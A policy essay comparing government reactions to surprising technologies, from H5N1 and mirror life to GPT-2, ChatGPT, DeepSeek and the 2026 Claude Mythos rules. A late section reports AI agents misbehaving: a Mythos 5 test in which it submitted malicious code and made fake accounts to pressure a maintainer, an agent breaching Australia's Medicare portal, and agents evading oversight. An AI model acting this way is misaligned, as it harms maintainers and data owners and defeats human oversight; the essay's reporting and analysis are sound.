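In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result with a hybrid virus. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The NIH had paid for both projects, so part of the American government had known about the research from the beginning. Most other officials and nearly all of the public found out that autumn.

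In December a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on 20 January 2012 and kept it up for a year. The board changed its mind in March after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared almost complete. The only binding measure was the Dutch government's requirement that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. The US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous germs and toxins.

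A tougher response came in October 2014, when the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The altered flu viruses were three years old by then, but that summer federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. These accidents were also a shock, so the pause is consistent with the claim that shocks bring harsher rules. However, it followed evidence of carelessness at respected institutions rather than the disclosure of a new ability, so it is a better example of rules tightening after a loss of trust.

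The pause lasted 38 months. In December 2017 the health department replaced it with a case-by-case review of proposed experiments. The White House issued a broader review policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make a germ more harmful or contagious) until the government had a replacement policy. He also ended funding for such research in China and some other countries. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the replacement.

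The order came after a change of president and five years of argument over whether the Covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. No new experiment had prompted it. American rules on this research have tightened, loosened and tightened again since 2011, and only the first tightening followed the disclosure of a new capability.

### The synthetic cell and mirror life

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had built a bacterial genome of about a million DNA letters from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. Newspapers reported the creation of artificial life. The institute had briefed officials in advance and had published earlier stages of the work, including a synthetic virus genome in 2003 and a smaller bacterial genome in 2008. Most of the public therefore learned of the work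 suddenly, while the officials who had followed it had been exposed to it gradually.

That same day President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the subject and report within six months. In December it advised against a moratorium or new laws and recommended "prudent vigilance", which meant regular reviews and better coordination between agencies. Dozens of environmental and other groups condemned the report. In 2012 a coalition of 111 organisations called for a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms, but the government did not impose one.

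Clinton had responded to Dolly just as quickly, but he also banned federal funding for human cloning, while Obama imposed no ban. Briefing officials in advance may have helped, since those who already understood the experiment could explain what it did not make possible. But nobody had talked about using the synthetic bacterium for human reproduction, and that difference could alone explain the calmer response.

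In December 2024, Venter and 37 other scientists gave a much earlier warning in *Science*, about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. They thought that building one would take at least ten years, and asked governments and funders not to support any attempt.

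Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and disagreed about some of the steps towards a mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins might make long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, but a mirror ribosome, which would assemble them, would also bring a mirror cell closer. In the first year after the warning, restraint was voluntary and no country imposed a ban.

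### What early warning and briefing seem to change

| | Speed | Legal force | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 81 days to an NIH committee | Funding condition; local ordinances | Federally funded research; companies mostly complied | Main limits about six years; weaker guidelines still apply |
| Modified food, EU | About three months from the first shipments to a national ban | Binding law | Growing, importing and selling | Moratorium under six years; later laws still in force |
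| Modified food, US | Policy in place before sale | Existing law; disclosure law in 2016 | Safety and, later, labels | Still in force |
| H5N1, US | About three months to official advice | Advice, then funding conditions | Federally funded research | 38-month pause; new suspension in 2025 |
| Synthetic cell, US | Same day | Advice | Whole field, but only for review | No restriction |
| Mirror life | No official ban in the first year | Voluntary | Attempts to build mirror bacteria | Too early to judge |

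Early warning most clearly affected who wrote the rules and what form they took. It did not make governments slower to respond. Because Berg's committee spoke first, it could propose the NIH committee and the meeting that became the basis for the guidelines. By the time Congress had bills to consider, the guidelines were already in place as an alternative. Guidelines are also easier to relax than statutes. The NIH revised its rules repeatedly within four years, while the EU took more than two decades to make an exception to its 2001 directive. That flexibility would have been a weakness if the danger had turned out to be real.

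Briefing officials is no substitute for warning the public, or vice versa. The NIH knew about the H5N1 experiments because it was funding them, but this did not prepare the rest of the government or the public. In Cambridge, national publicity about recombinant DNA did not make up for an evasive local advertisement. The people who need advance notice include those with the power to object and those who will live near the laboratories.

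None of this proves that warning or briefing leads to milder rules. Recombinant DNA, the synthetic cell and mirror life each came with a warning or a briefing, and none has led to a national statute in the United States. But most new technologies never get their own statute. If four in five avoid one regardless of what their makers do, all three would avoid one about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The makers also chose whether to warn or brief anyone. Academic biologists who depended on public grants had more reason to warn people than a seed company with a product to sell, and governments may treat the two differently whether or not they give a warning.

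Mirror life also shows why a warning's success shouldn't be judged by how mild the resulting rules are. Berg's group wanted to resume most of its experiments safely, so light regulation suited it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria want nobody to build them. If governments ban attempts to build them before anyone can succeed, the rules will be harsh because the warning came early.

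## AI releases from GPT-2 to DeepSeek

OpenAI tried an early warning of its own in February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word). Given an opening line, GPT-2 could write a page or more that mostly made sense, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to invent news stories, impersonate others and flood social media with abuse, so it released only a much smaller version. It pointed to biotechnology as a field that had long debated what to publish, and suggested that governments monitor AI more systematically.

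Officials did almost nothing about GPT-2. They did far more after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and they reacted within days when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025. Neither later release was a great technical advance on existing models.

### GPT-2: an alarming announcement and no restrictions

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps. The February version was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the May version was about a quarter. OpenAI released a half-size version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions privately with research partners.

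The delay produced some evidence about the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Automatic detectors were right about 90–95% of the time, but a detector that misjudges 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. Withholding the model could only delay wider access, because more than five groups had already replicated it. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that the company was finishing its plan mainly to give others a complete example of a staged release.

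The U.S. House Intelligence Committee held a hearing 119 days after the announcement, but GPT-2 was not the main reason for it. The transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), is mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. A doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, made without AI, had recently drawn millions of views in 48 hours. The chairman mentioned machine-written text only briefly. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the committee that the government could have been measuring progress in faked media for years, because researchers had developed the technology in the open. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he wrote that large-scale regulation might eventually be worth considering, but that he wanted better public information first.

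That December, Congress put two provisions on deepfakes into the annual defence act. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) explains that the director of national intelligence had to report on foreign governments' use of faked media, including "machine-generated text", and could award up to $5 million in prizes for detecting altered media. The law firm Cravath's *ChatGPT and Text Fakes* later called the act "merely research-based". A second federal law, which LegiScan's *US SB2904* (2020) dates to December 2020, supported research on generative adversarial networks, an image-faking technique that GPT-2 did not use. None of these provisions restricted what developers could build or publish.

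Lawmakers did criminalize some uses of AI that year. Virginia banned distributing deepfake pornography without the subject's consent, and Texas banned deceptive videos meant to sway an election, both offenses punishable by up to a year in jail. Those laws dealt with identifiable victims and harm that legislators could watch on a screen. GPT-2's release involved neither, and few people outside the field could try the version OpenAI was worried about. The case shows that an alarming announcement is not enough to bring rules, but it is a poor test of what happens when the whole public is shocked.

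### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that transformative AI would arrive in a single leap. In 2025 it called that caution "outsized", and thezvi quotes a version of the passage with "disproportionate" instead.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also denied that anyone had based the decision on expecting a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He worried more that the company's new account would make developers keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

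The documents from 2019 support Brundage about the motive. In its announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and did not mention a leap to human-level AI. Clark testified that the company was unsure how serious the threat was and chose to be careful. The documents give Brundage less support about the method. In February, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but it did not lay out a series of larger releases. The term "staged release" appeared in an update in May, so the company seems to have adopted iterative deployment partway through.

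GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't prove the caution was a mistake. thezvi argues that nobody knew this beforehand, and that a developer releases a model in steps to find out while it can still stop. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's future models would differ so little.

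### ChatGPT: an old model in a new form

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without expecting much attention. OpenAI (2022) described it as the latest step in iterative deployment and said it was based on a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year. Developers had been able to buy access to similar models for months. OpenAI's John Schulman said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that ChatGPT's scores on standard tests did not differ substantially from its predecessors'. It was easier to use because people could talk to it.

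The response to ChatGPT astonished its makers. Two months after its release, it had more than 30 million users, according to a press report that Willison quotes in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. The public had encountered the technology all at once, after developers had been exposed to it gradually. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff worked with these models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

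Four months after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March 2023, but four of the experts whose research it cited objected to it, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. No major laboratory paused, and no government forced one to.

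On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order limiting OpenAI's use of Italians' data. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) traces the order to powers in the EU's existing data protection law. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT had also suffered a data breach ten days before the order. None of these complaints concerned the model's capabilities, and the Garante had used similar powers against the video app TikTok in 2021.

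The block was short because OpenAI could meet the Garante's conditions. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The inquiry continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI appealed.

The day before the Italian order, by contrast, the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new statute for the time being. The same product had been released in both countries on the same day, and Britain's data protection law was still very close to the EU's.

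### Rules that were already on the way

The EU had been working on its AI Act since April 2021. The first draft regulated AI mainly by what people used it for, such as hiring or policing, which worked badly for a model with thousands of uses. Member states were discussing "general-purpose" systems by November 2021, and on 6 December 2022 they agreed on a text that covered such systems. ChatGPT had appeared only six days earlier, far too late to have prompted the work.

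ChatGPT probably did shape the content of the rules. The member states' text had left most of the detail for the European Commission to settle. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for developers of foundation models, and the final law has two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Both sets of duties began to apply in August 2025.

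Popularity also created opponents of strict rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models, hoping to protect European AI companies. Seven months earlier, Italy had been the first Western country to block ChatGPT, although an independent regulator made that decision.

US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. Some of the groundwork predated ChatGPT. Congress had ordered a framework for managing AI risks in a law passed in January 2021, and the White House had published a set of principles, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in October 2022. The order added a requirement that developers of very powerful models give the government their safety test results. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's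 threshold, so it probably covered no model then on sale.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under fifteen months after it was issued. His administration called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land (2026), which covers the voluntary review scheme that Trump adopted in June 2026. Public concern about AI had hardly changed since the order was issued, but a new president had taken office. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly after a shock and a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

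China's rules had a similar mix of causes. Its regulators finished rules on AI-generated media five days before ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 they added binding rules on public chatbots, which seem to be a more direct response to ChatGPT, although it was never officially available in China.

### DeepSeek: capability, data or nationality?

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek had shown an early version of R1 in November 2024. In December it published the model underlying R1 and reported that its final training run had cost under $6 million. Specialists noticed, but the wider public did not until DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart a week after R1's release. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. thezvi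 found it "bizarre" how much the exact timing of R1's release had mattered.

The first restrictions came within two weeks. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Texas and Taiwan barred the app from government devices the next day, and Australia did so on 4 February. In mid-February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them about ten weeks later after changing its practices.

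Officials do not seem to have been reacting to capability. They did not treat o1 the same way, and R1 itself was not their main worry, even though anyone could download it and run it without DeepSeek's help. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own cloud services within days, and the American government did not stop them.

Data security explains the Italian and South Korean measures well. Both regulators applied privacy law, and South Korea's suspension ended once DeepSeek had dealt with the main complaints. Italy's regulator, the Garante, had treated OpenAI, an American company, in much the same way two years earlier. It took 10 days to act against DeepSeek, compared with 120 for OpenAI, but by then it had already been through the whole procedure once.

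DeepSeek's Chinese origin better explains the Texan ban, which also covered the Chinese social media app RedNote and several share-trading apps. None of these had remarkable AI, and the only obvious thing they shared was a link to China. Taiwan had already restricted Chinese technology in government for years. Concerns about nationality and data handling overlap, because DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law can oblige companies to help the intelligence services. An official who fears that law will object to a Chinese app however carefully its makers handle data. Separating the two motives would require a Chinese model whose app kept all its data abroad, or an American one that sent its users' data to China.

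The argument over export controls was about capability, and both sides cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and had issued a sweeping new rule in January 2025, a week before R1 appeared. Critics said R1 proved that the controls had failed, since a Chinese laboratory had caught up anyway. Supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a shortage of chips was still holding Chinese laboratories back and that the controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it had an interest in the outcome. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In May it dropped the January rule before companies had to comply with most of it, and in July it agreed to allow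 H20 sales again.

| Response | Time from release | Legal force | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: US defence act | 10 months | Reporting duty on officials | Foreign use of faked media and text | No restriction on developers |
| ChatGPT: Italian order | 120 days | Urgent order under existing law | One company's use of Italians' data | 29 days |
| ChatGPT: US executive order | 11 months | Binding reporting duty | Developers of very large models | Under 15 months |
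| ChatGPT: EU general-purpose rules | 32 months until they applied | Statute with fines | All general-purpose models sold in the EU | Still in force |
| DeepSeek: Italian order | 10 days | Urgent order under existing law | One company's use of Italians' data | No end date |
| DeepSeek: South Korean suspension | 26 days | Advice, which the company followed | New downloads | About 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek: device bans in Texas, Taiwan and Australia | 11–15 days | Binding on public bodies | Government devices | No end date |

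### Can mass use be the surprise?

The public reaction to ChatGPT suggests that people can be as surprised when millions start using a known capability as when they learn of a new one. GPT-3 was a much bigger technical step than ChatGPT, but its release to selected developers in 2020 led to hardly any official action. ChatGPT added little to the underlying technology, yet Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the months after its release. Similarly, the reaction to DeepSeek followed the app's popularity more closely than the publication of the research.

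One objection is that the capability was not really known. Tens of thousands of developers had used it, but most legislators had not, and a model that answers plain questions is new to someone who can't write code. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that training the model on conversations had helped more than the team expected. This objection changes the claim's wording more than its substance, because a developer that judges novelty by test scores would still have failed to predict the shock.

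GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a more serious problem because it was a real advance and must have caused some of the alarm that people attribute to ChatGPT. Every measure in the table that followed ChatGPT also followed GPT-4, and the pause letter called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Italian order is the best evidence that mass use was enough by itself to provoke regulators, because the complaints in it would have applied equally to the older model.

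Even there, regulators may have responded to the number of users rather than to surprise. Suppose one user in 100,000 has an experience bad enough to complain about. Thirty thousand developers would probably produce no complaints, while 30 million members of the public would produce about 300. A privacy regulator would have far more reason to act in the second case, even if ChatGPT had taken ten years to gain its users. Rapid growth brings surprise and complaints at the same time, so we can't tell from these releases how much of the response was due to each.

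## Claude Mythos and the government response of 2026

Claude Mythos is a case of surprise without mass use, whereas ChatGPT brought both at once. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and gave it only to selected organisations. Within three months the US government was choosing who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by December members of Congress had proposed stricter AI laws than any before them. However, over the same months, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) also alarmed officials by breaking into computer systems and evading human oversight.

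### A leak, then an announcement

The public learned of Mythos by accident, twelve days early. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a data store that anyone could search, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and closed the store after Fortune alerted it. It also confirmed that a small group of customers was testing the model. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in hacking ability and planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to repair their own software. The leak therefore affected the timing of the disclosure more than its content.

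Anthropic followed with its planned announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did not plan to release this version to the general public.

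Anthropic published details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash of a document describing the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it doesn't reveal the contents. Once the makers fix the flaw, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company had described the flaw in April.

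Several partners had used Mythos for weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. Security specialists could also have expected something like it. In February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 could already find unknown flaws in working software. For nearly everyone else, the disclosure was sudden, and they could not try the model themselves.

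OpenAI had disclosed GPT-2 in much the same way in 2019, but officials responded to Claude Mythos within weeks. The two disclosures were too similar to explain the difference. A better explanation is that Anthropic could point to real flaws that other organisations had since repaired, while OpenAI could only describe how people might misuse GPT-2. By 2026, AI was also far more widely used and the public was more worried about it.

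### The signing that Trump called off

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the April announcement, especially among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

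Officials were by then negotiating a milder plan, which grew out of concern about models like Mythos, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Under a draft executive order, companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, 44 days after the announcement. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to the legal website Lawfare.

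Lobbying seems to have been decisive. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that day. Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the plan, but he now told Trump that voluntary testing would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also reportedly called Trump. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

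Many of Trump's supporters disagreed with the lobbyists. More than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release. The day after the cancelled ceremony, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the majorities are large.

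Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that over a year, opponents of regulation disrupted executive orders, tried to override state laws and stalled federal legislation. Meanwhile, Illinois passed its own AI safety bill.

### What the June order allows

Trump signed an order on 2 June that was nearly identical to the one he had shelved (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The new order cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

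Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme is voluntary, although some news outlets called it compulsory. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

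The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then let partners test the model for six weeks, the public would get it 72 days after the government did.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal authority, so the government could still restrict a model under other laws, such as those on exports. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's advice to its clients, likewise calls the order "voluntary in form" but highlights its process for reviewing models before release.

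### How voluntary review became approval

The White House began controlling access to Mythos before any order existed. By 22 May it had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had found that model almost as capable.

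If officials had been reacting only to capability, we would expect them to have treated the two models alike. Surprise could explain the difference, because Mythos was the first model of its kind and Anthropic had announced it with a warning of severe consequences. Officials may also have trusted one company more than the other, or had more practical worries about one of the access programmes. With only two models to compare, we can't tell which of these reasons mattered.

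Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a stronger measure. On the afternoon of 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

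On 26 June the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic praising "significant progress" in their negotiations and the company's commitment to help develop standards for security assessments. Lutnick may not have meant cooperation as a formal condition for lifting the controls, but other developers could see that Anthropic got its models back after cooperating.

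The government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that the government had never before asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. The next day, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the government clear its customers. The restrictions lasted about two weeks. When they ended, a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies did not need permission (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

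The official was right about the order's text, but a developer still had good reason to act as if it needed permission. Suppose waiting two weeks for clearance costs a company $100 million, and launching without it could lead to an export directive costing $600 million. Waiting then costs less on average if the chance of a directive is more than one in six. The company might have put that chance close to zero before 12 June, but it could hardly do so after two of Anthropic's models became unavailable in one evening.

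Sacks had therefore been right that voluntary review could turn into licensing. But the threat that turned it into licensing came from export law, which the order he fought did not change.

The rules also stayed secret. In late July, companies still did not know how the review would work or whether it was "truly voluntary", according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Officials finished the framework in August. It exempted lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By mid-October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.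 Outsiders still could not tell which models it covered, or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry began to miss President Biden's approach. His order had at least made public which models it covered.

### Misbehaving agents and a late warning to Australia

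Mythos had made officials worry about what people might do with a hacking model, and over the summer they also had to worry about what models might do unprompted. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In July the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

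An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tighter rules for AI.

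The reaction fits the research on signal potential, since a breach with minor effects can still be a sign of worse to come. The delay gave Australians a second reason for anger, because their government learned in September both what an agent could do and that officials had not been told for about three months. If OpenAI had reported the breach in June, officials could still have objected to the breach itself, but not to the delay. It isn't possible to tell from this case how much each contributed to the planned crackdown. A late report also doesn't prove that a company hid anything, because it can take time to trace what an agent has done.

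Warnings from inside the companies added to the alarm. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill to monitor such research as a direct response. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

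Politicians and campaigners responded quickly to these events. In September, the California senator Schiff (2026) described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Three days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory standards and independent audits. They cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts as their reasons, and did not mention Mythos. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

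### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, among its leaders. He told it to keep the United States ahead in AI but did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). 720 The Voice's *Trump Launches Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that the announcement followed a White House meeting where AI executives agreed to regulate themselves.

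Self-regulation did not last long. When the Force began work in mid-October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

It is hard to tell how legally binding this requirement is. It looks like an order, but Trump had not explained what the Force could do to a company that refused. After the events of June, though, a developer might not want to risk refusing.

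### Three bills in December

Congress had been working on AI safety since at least the early summer, when a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it seven weeks later, on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed developers that spent more on AI in higher tiers.

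People who wanted federal AI rules disagreed about whether those rules should override state laws. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, a supporter praised that narrower bill for offering uniform standards instead of different rules in fifty states.

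Anthropic, which had warned the public about Mythos, was also lobbying over the details, and it was not asking for the strictest response. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model.

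In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced what became the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December there were three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
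| Republican sponsor | Yes (Maloy) | No | No |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
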